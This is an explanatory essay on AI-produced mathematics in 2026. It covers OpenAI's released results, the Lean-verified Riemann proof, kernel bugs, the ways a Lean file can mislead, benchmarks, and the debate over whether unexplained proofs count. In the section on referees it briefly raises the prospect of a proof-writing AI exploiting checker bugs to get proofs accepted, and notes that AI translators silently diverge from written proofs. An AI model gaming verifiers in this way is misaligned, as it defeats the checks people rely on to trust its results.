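| Combinatorics | Five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ |
| Geometry | Some nine-dimensional shape can't be cut into ten pieces that are all narrower than the whole |
| Group theory | If an algorithm can do the calculations in a group, the group fits inside a simple group with a finite description |
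| Quantum computing | A quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently if it can consult the right table of ordinary yes-or-no answers |

Most of these results were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average one took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if every failed attempt cost as much, the total would be between $400,000 and $4 million, less than the $6.5 million that the tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost at public prices. The quasi-Riemann proof was an exception because OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for it.

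OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate was therefore about 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions. Ten months earlier, DeepMind's Aletheia had found new solutions to fewer than 1% of 700 Erdős problems, most of them much less important.

These rates depend heavily on which problems were on the list. Henry Wilton, who works on infinite groups, complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI hadn't explained how it selected them. Three hours is also a short time for research, and longer attempts might succeed more than 9% of the time.

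### What specialists found in the papers

Lean checks establish the correctness of only part of the release. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, gives 300 formalized main results, compared with 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports running all the Lean files and finding them internally consistent. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results might have problems.

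OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts on 7 October, leaving 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI also repaired 14 other papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within days.

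The specialists who looked at their own fields were mostly impressed by the choice of problems. Xiaolei Wu recognised almost all the major open problems in group theory, and had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT, without success. But some of Wu's colleagues said the solved problems in their own fields weren't very important.

Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems he thought "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun that Hannah Alpert later extended, and both papers appeared in the solutions. He called the solutions deeply creative. The model had applied his technique where he hadn't thought to use it, which is combinational creativity in Boden's sense.

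Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, had a less comfortable experience with its proof. The conjecture concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approach the best answer to a hard problem. Suppose you want to divide the people in a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless P equals NP.

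OpenAI's proof has a Lean certificate, so the conjecture is true. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages his wife, Moshkovitz, sent him after reading the paper. She found it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble one of the main claims from pieces scattered across the paper. But she also said the proof introduces a completely new error-correcting code, which she called "alien craziness", and thought there was a lot to learn from it.

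### The permanent and the determinant

In November, AI went beyond the October release on two questions about how much calculation a problem requires. One was VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two formulas that look almost the same. For the matrix with rows a, b and c, d, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a larger matrix, both formulas multiply together one entry from each row and column, in every possible way. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. If the rows are people, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the person can do the job and 0 if not, the permanent counts the ways to give everyone a different job they can do.

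A matrix with 20 rows and columns has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. Because of the minus signs, adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant. You can therefore turn most of the entries into zeros first, and the whole calculation takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. The permanent doesn't have this property, and the standard fast method for computing it takes about 20 million. Going from 20 to 40 rows and columns increases the number of multiplications about eightfold for the determinant and about two-million-fold for the permanent.

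This compares only known methods, and someone might still find a much better one for the permanent. VP contains the formulas that take only polynomially many additions and multiplications, meaning at most some fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant, who introduced both classes in the late 1970s, showed that the permanent is among the hardest formulas in VNP. VP ≠ VNP therefore means that no fixed power of n, whether n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰, is enough operations to compute the permanent for matrices of every size.

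An older way to measure the gap is by how large a determinant must be to express a given permanent. The 2×2 permanent is also a 2×2 determinant, because changing b to −b turns one formula into the other. For a 3×3 permanent, the smallest determinant that works is 7×7. From 2004 onwards, the best general result was that an n×n permanent needs a determinant with at least n²/2 rows. In the October release, AI improved this to a bound that grows like n³. Seven weeks later, it settled the whole question with the November theorem, which implies that the number of rows outgrows every fixed power of n.

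In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". It doesn't settle P versus NP because it covers only methods that add and multiply. An ordinary program can also inspect individual digits and use them to select its next step.

### Multiplying matrices

The school method for multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Strassen's method and its successors had lowered the exponent to about 2.37 by 2024, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. It can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries to fill in.

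One of the October papers lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). The second result is more surprising because it covers every possible method and contradicts what many experts believed. The exponent has a Lean proof, and outside researchers have re-proved the October method.

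For n = 10,000, which is 10⁴, the exponents give these numbers of operations:

| Method | Growth | Operations for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| School method | n³ | 10¹², a trillion |
| Best before October 2026 | About n^2.37 | About 3 billion |
| OpenAI's method | n^2.25 | 10⁹, a billion |
| What many had hoped for | n² | 10⁸, a hundred million |

An exponent describes only how the work grows with the size of the matrix. At n = 10,000, the exponents alone suggest that the new method is a thousand times faster than the school method and three times faster than the previous best. But the number of operations is closer to c · n^2.25, where c is a constant that the exponent leaves out. If c is 1,000, the new method has no advantage over the school method at that size. If c is a million, it is faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, and storing one of those would take about 80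 petabytes.

These values of c are invented, but the constants in methods like this are typically enormous. The exponent is important for understanding multiplication, but it is unlikely to make computers faster.

An even more extreme example from the October release is a way to multiply two whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. Mathematicians had been stuck at n log n for decades. Aaronson writes that the new running time raises the logarithm to a power of about 0.9999999999999 instead of 1. For numbers with a billion digits, that saves less than one step in a trillion, even if the constant factors are the same.

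### The Millennium problems that remain

In September, OpenAI's agents solved one of the six Millennium problems that were still open. None of the October results solved a Millennium problem, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), although Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one of the October proofs would have earned a person an "instant Fields Medal".

The agents succeeded on one of six problems, but they might have succeeded on more if staff hadn't soon moved them off the other five. They used an average of less than 34 billion tokens on each of those five, compared with 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

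In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. Noam Brown of OpenAI said at the time that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but hadn't spent much on any of them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Brown as adding, "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)." By early December, AI had helped settle two of the six unsolved Millennium problems and half of Yang–Mills.

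P versus NP is the best candidate for a different kind of problem, because researchers have proved that several families of methods can't solve it. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that if every program could use an extra source of answers, P would equal NP with some sources but not with others. Many standard arguments work equally well whichever source is added, so they can't be used to settle the question. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a common type of argument that a problem is hard would also provide a way to break certain codes, so the argument must fail if those codes are secure.

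Such barriers rule out only particular methods, though. Claude's August paper on the zeta function showed that its method could never prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a different method proved it three months later.

The other problems don't have barriers of this kind. Proving the Hodge conjecture requires showing that certain smaller shapes always exist, and there is no general method for building them. One of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew dealt with part of the problem, a well-known test case called Weil classes, but the model's argument failed.

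For the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, mathematicians can predict the number of independent solutions when the related function is non-zero at the special point, or is zero there in the simplest way, but they know very little about the other cases. The October release includes a "2-converse" theorem for some of the curves the conjecture covers. This type of result usually proves part of the conjecture in the simple cases. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that in September Claude beat the record for these curves within days, after mathematicians had searched for years. Mathematicians usually measure a curve's complexity by its number of independent solutions, so Claude found an extreme example, which gives little help with a proof.

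AI has already done the construction for Yang–Mills, the part many people would have expected to need human judgement most. Three months of mostly brief attempts are too little to conclude that any of the four is beyond AI's reach.

### What benchmarks can measure

Companies usually measure AI's mathematical ability with fixed sets of questions. Epoch AI launched one of the hardest, FrontierMath, in November 2024. It has hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. At first, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its model o3. By September 2026 the top score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd (October 2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

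The 2024 score prompted complaints when Epoch revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to almost all the questions. Epoch apologised for not saying so earlier. A more lasting limitation is that every question needs a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check, so a model can get it right with a good guess or an incomplete argument. The question writers also had to know the answers already, so even a score of 100% wouldn't involve any new mathematics.

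Epoch has a separate benchmark made of unsolved problems, which avoids the second limitation. The answers can't leak because nobody has found them yet, and any solution is a new result. An early version had 14 problems, none of them on the scale of the Millennium problems. GPT-5.4 was the first model to solve one, a "moderately interesting" question about hypergraphs (networks whose links can each join more than two points).

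But 14 problems are too few for a precise score, and a model gets no credit for coming close. Also, once someone publishes a solution, later models may have been trained on it, so Epoch has to keep finding new problems that are hard enough to be interesting but not so hard that every model scores zero.

Judgements based on these tests have quickly gone out of date. In June, Scientific American described language models as "useful—albeit deeply flawed—assistants" for research, on the basis of the second batch of First Proof questions. OpenAI released its 372 results less than four months later.

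Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a review of an earlier model, lists three important activities that its tests couldn't measure: making interesting conjectures, generalising existing results, and applying techniques from one field to a seemingly unrelated one. There is now good evidence on the last two, but much less on conjectures. Sauer's trick turned up in two distant problems. McBurnett reports that the company Axiom extended the Riemann proof's method to whole families of number fields within ten days of the proof, though the extension still depends on three published theorems that Axiom hasn't formalized.

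### Readable arguments, new concepts and good questions

The evidence of AI's shortcomings is strongest for its writing. Moshkovitz's complaints were about a proof that was correct and inventive, and Wilton thought the quality of the October papers varied wildly. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. First Proof's referees had noticed the same habit in June. OpenAI has promised better citations and explanations in future releases.

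Models seem to do better when their task is to explain and a person directs them. Within ten days of the announcement, Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University released a 73-page account of the Riemann proof, drafted by Claude at his request, that states which steps were accepted without checking. It is much shorter than Rubinstein's guide. Models may therefore write badly partly because their developers reward proofs for being correct but not for being clear.

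AI is also becoming useful for checking other people's mathematics. About 90 people and their coding agents translated Masullo's 940-page manuscript on the generalised Riemann hypothesis into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the manuscript as it stands doesn't prove it.

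New concepts are harder to assess. The code in the Unique Games proof is a new mathematical object, and Claude's long chain of theta lifts gave Alpöge a substitute for a tool he lacked. Leech and colleagues write that the quasi-Riemann paper contains a new sieve, a device for picking out primes, and that four other papers in the release cite the result. The proof about equations with solutions in fractions also relies on two other new papers. So the model was building on its own theorems, as people do when they develop a theory. But an error in one paper can then invalidate others, and a single wrong sign invalidated all three of the withdrawn papers.

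A theory also needs definitions that other people want to use, and the evidence that AI can produce these is weaker. Moshkovitz suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture has a proof that uses a more natural code. Alpöge thinks the main lesson of the Riemann proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. In his view, any serious difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, Claude completed a proof that better definitions would have made easier, but didn't supply those definitions. It may also be too early to tell. The value of Szemerédi's lemma about networks became clear only when people used it elsewhere, and most of the AI-written proofs are less than three months old.

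AI's most famous results of 2026 all answered questions that people had asked. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Claude came closest to choosing its own question in August, when it failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and instead proved a bound on the share of zeros. This smaller target was a sensible choice, but mathematicians had been working on that bound since 1942.

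Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect AI to help "by enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". This is plausible, since solved problems suggest new ones, but it describes what people may do with AI's answers. Hardly anyone has tested whether a model can ask good questions itself. Such a test is much harder to run than giving a model 4,000 existing problems and counting the proofs, because mathematicians would have to judge the model's conjectures without knowing who wrote them, then wait to see which ones led to further results.

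## How can anyone check a proof that is too long to read?

Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months. But the people who know Lean best were confident that the proof was correct within about a day of its release, because a program could check the steps and they only had to check the statement of the theorem themselves.

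### What the kernel checks

A complete Lean proof can be very short:

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem double_two : double 2 = 4 :=
  rfl
```

The first line defines the double of a natural number as that number plus itself. The second states that the double of 2 is 4, and the third proves it. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. It's enough here because Lean can replace `double 2` with 2 + 2, do the addition and get 4 on both sides. If the second line had a 5 instead of the 4, Lean would compare 4 with 5 and reject the proof.

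The kernel is the part of Lean that makes this decision. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, which works like a specification, and a proof is a term, an object that has to meet the specification. The kernel checks the term piece by piece and accepts or rejects it. People and AI models usually write instructions, which a part of Lean called the elaborator turns into a term. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura, describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". It can make any number of mistakes, as long as the kernel rejects the bad terms.

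So a Lean check is only as reliable as Lean's logic and the kernel's code. Hales explains why mathematicians can trust the logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that careless reasoning about sets leads to a contradiction. One solution was set theory with stricter axioms, which most mathematicians now take as their foundation, and another was type theory, which makes Russell's paradox a grammatical error. Lean uses a version of type theory. Work from 1997 shows how to translate set theory into this kind of type theory, and how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore probably imply one in set theory with those axioms, though the kernel's code could still have bugs.

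### How a Lean file can mislead

The simplest problem is a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because it can make a hard theorem easy to prove. Only a person who reads the statement can catch either mistake.

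A file can also change what familiar words and symbols mean. If the first line of the toy example defined `double n` as n + n + 1, Lean would accept a proof that the double of 2 is 5. A tool called the comparator guards against this. Someone writes a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. The comparator then checks that the theorem in the submitted files matches that statement, including the definitions it depends on.

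Another trick is to assume the result. Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, even 2 + 2 = 5, or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A one-line command lists everything a theorem assumes, which for ordinary mathematics should be at most three standard axioms. One treats equivalent statements as equal, one allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and one lets us treat related objects as the same.

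A successful build guarantees none of this. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny files that all build without errors. One correctly proves that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, 1 counts as a prime number. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six bad files, and rerunning the proof through the kernel exposed another. The remaining three passed every automatic check in the test because their proofs were valid and only their definitions were misleading.

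### Bugs in the kernel

The last possibility is that the kernel itself accepts a false proof, which happened in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you will always reach 1. Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean and an old version of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the proof, but it was wrong because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

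Paulson, who works on the rival system Isabelle, points out that Isabelle has had bugs like this too. He argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel and then relies on second checkers to make up for it. He considers these checkers a cumbersome backup that can also fail, and he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past the main kernel.

There were soon several such cases. With help from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, the Lean developers used an AI trained for cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. The AI found some, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. But the Collatz episode showed that a second checker may not be very independent, because lean4lean, which follows the official kernel's design closely, had the same bug.

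Since October, Lean has come with two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) recommends running both, since a fault in the software underneath one is unlikely to affect the other. He also warns that rechecking everything externally won't scale to the largest projects. One already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of a billion.

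Bugs outside Lean's kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean's display marked as a correct proof. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

### Checking the Riemann files

Alpöge's files were built for version 4.33.1, so it was especially important not to rely on a clean build. According to Quanta Magazine, Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to compile them, shortly before noon on 20 November, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon did so a few hours later. DeDeo said he would be "very surprised if there were any secret tricks".

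In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged each check as it finished. The table combines his results with those the Lean and Mathlib communities reported the next day.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The files don't compile | Build all 175,187 of them | No errors |
| The proof assumes something extra | List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
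| Someone changed a definition in Mathlib | Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| The proof is of a different statement | Run the comparator and a similar tool in con-leche | Both found an exact match |
| A kernel bug let a false step through | Recheck the proof with Lean's kernel and several independent ones | All accepted it |

Some of the checks ran into technical problems. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't process one type of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche. Five files exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed once he raised it. The comparator was still running that evening.

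A Lean file could in principle contain code that interferes with its own checking. To prevent this, Sutherland and others exported the proof to a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, which can't run code, for the checkers to read. Nanoda took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads, and con-leche just over three minutes on 64.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed it. By then dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same export. The communities judged the proof by four criteria that Xena had published on 12 November, eight days before anyone outside Anthropic saw the files. Rubinstein separately compiled the original, listed its axioms and ran two kernels on it, with no errors.

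### The lines a person has to read

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements for all five theorems, or 24 with the list of axioms. That is roughly one line for every 900,000 in the proof. The Riemann hypothesis itself takes two lines, which mean that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

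The condition that s is not 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib's version gets an arbitrary one there. In *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recall a "somewhat embarrassing episode" when Loeffler first announced a formal statement without this condition. Two other mathematicians pointed out that nobody knew what the arbitrary value was. If it had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, making the statement false merely because of how Mathlib fills the gap. The value is about −0.977, so this problem did not arise, but the condition was added anyway.

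These two lines rely on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which is much longer. Loeffler and Stoll tested that definition by proving well-known facts from it, including Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6 and his product over the primes. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass these tests. Their paper appeared in July 2025, 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude's argument.

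The release supplied its own formal statements about Dirichlet L-functions, so these needed to be checked too. Two of them include the condition that the real part of s is above 0. Without it they would be false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros whose real part is exactly 0. Mathematicians don't count those zeros as counterexamples to the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

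Other theorems are much harder to state. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since a mistake in the list would probably have made it false. That evidence is reasonable, but weaker than what people have for the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

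Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. Xena estimates that the code doesn't state the main theorem for about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. This estimate leaves about 250 results with a formal proof of the main theorem, fewer than the 300 in press reports. In August, Tao (2026) announced in *Palomar* a public registry to help readers who don't know Lean judge what a file proves.

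### The Lean proof and the written proof

A Lean check doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is correct, even when the formal statement is. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can repair a gap or take a different route without saying so, because it only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one.

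They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't rule out good translations of ordinary papers. The practical consequence for Navier–Stokes is fairly narrow. The theorem is true because it has a formal proof in Lean, but that doesn't show that every step in the 166-page paper is correct. Anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper should check it by hand or find it in the Lean files. The Riemann proof doesn't have this problem because it was released only in Lean.

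### How reliable are referees?

The usual alternative to Lean is refereeing, in which a journal asks one or more experts to read a paper before publication. It can work very well. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took a year to repair. But *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) also describes how Vladimir Voevodsky discovered, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. Nobody had noticed, because people rarely check the difficult technical parts of a trusted author's work. Voevodsky spent his last years on foundations for computer-checked mathematics.

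Referees worked for years on Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct, so he set out to produce a formal proof.

Nobody knows how often published mathematics is wrong, but AI now makes rough estimates possible. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used AI to scan more than 65,000 papers from a public archive and reported errors in 6.1% of those on category theory and 11.4% of those on dynamical systems. Not all of these papers had been refereed, and AI can miss errors or report ones that aren't there.

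Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers for *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*. The AI found mistakes in five, and he confirmed all of them by hand. One was in his own paper, in a calculation he already doubted, so this wasn't a random sample.

Google DeepMind has used Gemini 4 to translate about 28,000 papers into Lean. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), the project marked an important claim as false in 1,109 of them, about 4%. DeepMind warns that a flagged paper isn't necessarily wrong, because the error may be in the translation. The labels show that AI agents reviewed the translations and that nobody had contacted the papers' authors.

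These figures aren't directly comparable with Lean's record. Many errors in papers are small, such as a missing condition or a wrong constant, and the main result still holds, whereas Lean rejects a proof for any error. Triggering the kernel bugs of 2026 also required unusual code that builds terms directly, which ordinary proofs don't need. But an AI that developers reward for getting proofs accepted might exploit such a bug, so it makes sense to check anything AI writes with several kernels.

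### Can anyone be certain?

On the day Alpöge released the proof, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. Taken literally, this is true, because the people who read the statements could all have misunderstood them, every checker could share an undiscovered bug, or set theory could contain a contradiction.

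But the same standard would rule out almost everything mathematicians believe. They routinely rely on published theorems they haven't checked, and a contradiction in set theory would undermine those too. Several independent kernels have now accepted the Riemann proof, including two with formal guarantees, and the statement about the zeta function has been available since 2025. Very few long proofs have had such strong evidence of correctness. Running more checkers would not address the association's other complaint, that nobody understands the proof.

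The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more careful objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that people have verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He wouldn't say he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That's fair, and most people who accept the Riemann proof are trusting others to have run the checks properly. But they can also run the checks themselves, using the exported proof and instructions that Sutherland published. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on a large server.

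## Does a proof count as a breakthrough if nobody understands it?

After the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known advocates, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Maksym Radziwiłł also objected that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?". Some mathematicians think such a proof isn't a breakthrough yet, or even a solution.

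### The argument from understanding

The argument has three steps:

1. Mathematicians aim above all to understand mathematics.
2. They valued proofs of famous conjectures largely because anyone who found one had usually understood something new.
3. A proof that gives nobody new understanding therefore lacks most of what made such proofs valuable.

People who defend this view often cite William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of their subject. In a passage that Tao quotes, he wrote that mathematicians aren't trying to meet "some abstract production quota" of theorems and proofs.

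Part of Thurston's evidence came from his own career. In the early 1970s he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. He proved one major theorem after another, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, some because they had been advised that he was solving all its good problems. Thurston thought good problems remained, and he blamed his papers, which gave people theorems but little of the way he thought about them. When he later turned to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas, and the field grew.

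Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, applied the argument to AI in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026) posted it on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. The medallists describe famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses". Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new methods, and other mathematicians then gave talks on the result, discussed it and simplified it until students could learn it from a textbook.

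The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground". They accept that AI could speed up real understanding, but they think an idea from AI will never become "fully alive" unless people are willing to develop it and connect it to the rest of mathematics.

Tao's August essay explains how a proxy can fail. He cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He expects AI to make this problem worse, partly because generative models are good at producing things that look right, and partly because AI companies profit from results they can advertise.

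Tao then tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem-solving, and keeps having to add to it. If they only want as many solutions as possible, they will get a lot of wrong ones. If the solutions must also be correct, they may get a verified proof that nobody understands. Even a correct and readable proof may have no effect if other mathematicians never absorb it. He ends up with five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. He considers the last stage the slowest and the most valuable. He points out that AI also depends on it, because models learned from theories that people spent centuries refining.

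Tao also proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no person can properly explain as "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. His essay is dated 18 August, three months before the Riemann proof, so he can't have designed this test to exclude it. The proof would probably have failed the test in November, since Alpöge admitted that he knew little about some of the mathematics it relies on.

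### What a bare answer is worth

Not all mathematicians agree that understanding comes first. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum. At one end, people mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that. At the other, they mainly want to understand and see problems as the means. Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong. (He discloses that OpenAI gives him free and early access to some models but has never paid him.)

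He does agree with the medallists that people learn from working on a problem even if they don't solve it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and got nowhere. But he noticed what happens if you write out the cubes and keep taking differences:

- The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125.
- Their differences are 7, 19, 37, 61.
- The differences of those are 12, 18, 24.
- The next differences are 6, 6.

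The numbers become constant after three rounds, and for nth powers they always reach n! after n rounds. He understood difference sequences much better when he later studied them because he had found this himself. Fewer people explore a problem this way once it has been solved, however clear the solution is and whether it came from a human or an AI. AI adds to this loss mainly by solving so many problems at once.

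In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that departments count papers and citations and that journals compete for results. He thinks it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September, and Doğan thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push for changes in what mathematicians reward. His criticism of the profession is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument, since a profession can reward the wrong thing for a long time.

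Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, so a verified theorem from a machine gives them another tool. Work on the Riemann hypothesis supports his argument. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis was true. Gary Miller's 1976 theorem about testing for primes, for example, assumed the generalised version. Once Alpöge and Claude had proved that version, mathematicians could drop the assumption from Miller's theorem without knowing why the zeros lie on the line.

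How much people learn from a bare answer also depends on how unsure they were before. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, so learning that it is 9/4 changed their minds about something important, whether or not they understood the proof. Most experts already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it is true surprised them less, and the reason it is true made up more of what they didn't know. The argument from understanding is therefore more persuasive for the Riemann hypothesis than for most of AI's other results.

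Nguyen also expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what machines produce, as they have done with long human proofs. History provides some evidence about whether understanding follows.

### Four colours and the 7/8 theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border always differ. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finally proved the theorem in 1976, using more than 1,000 hours of computer time. Their proof works like this:

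1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. This map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of nearly 1,500.
3. Whichever arrangement it contains, you can replace it with something smaller, colour the new map with four colours, and use that to colour the original with four. The computer checked this for every arrangement on the list.
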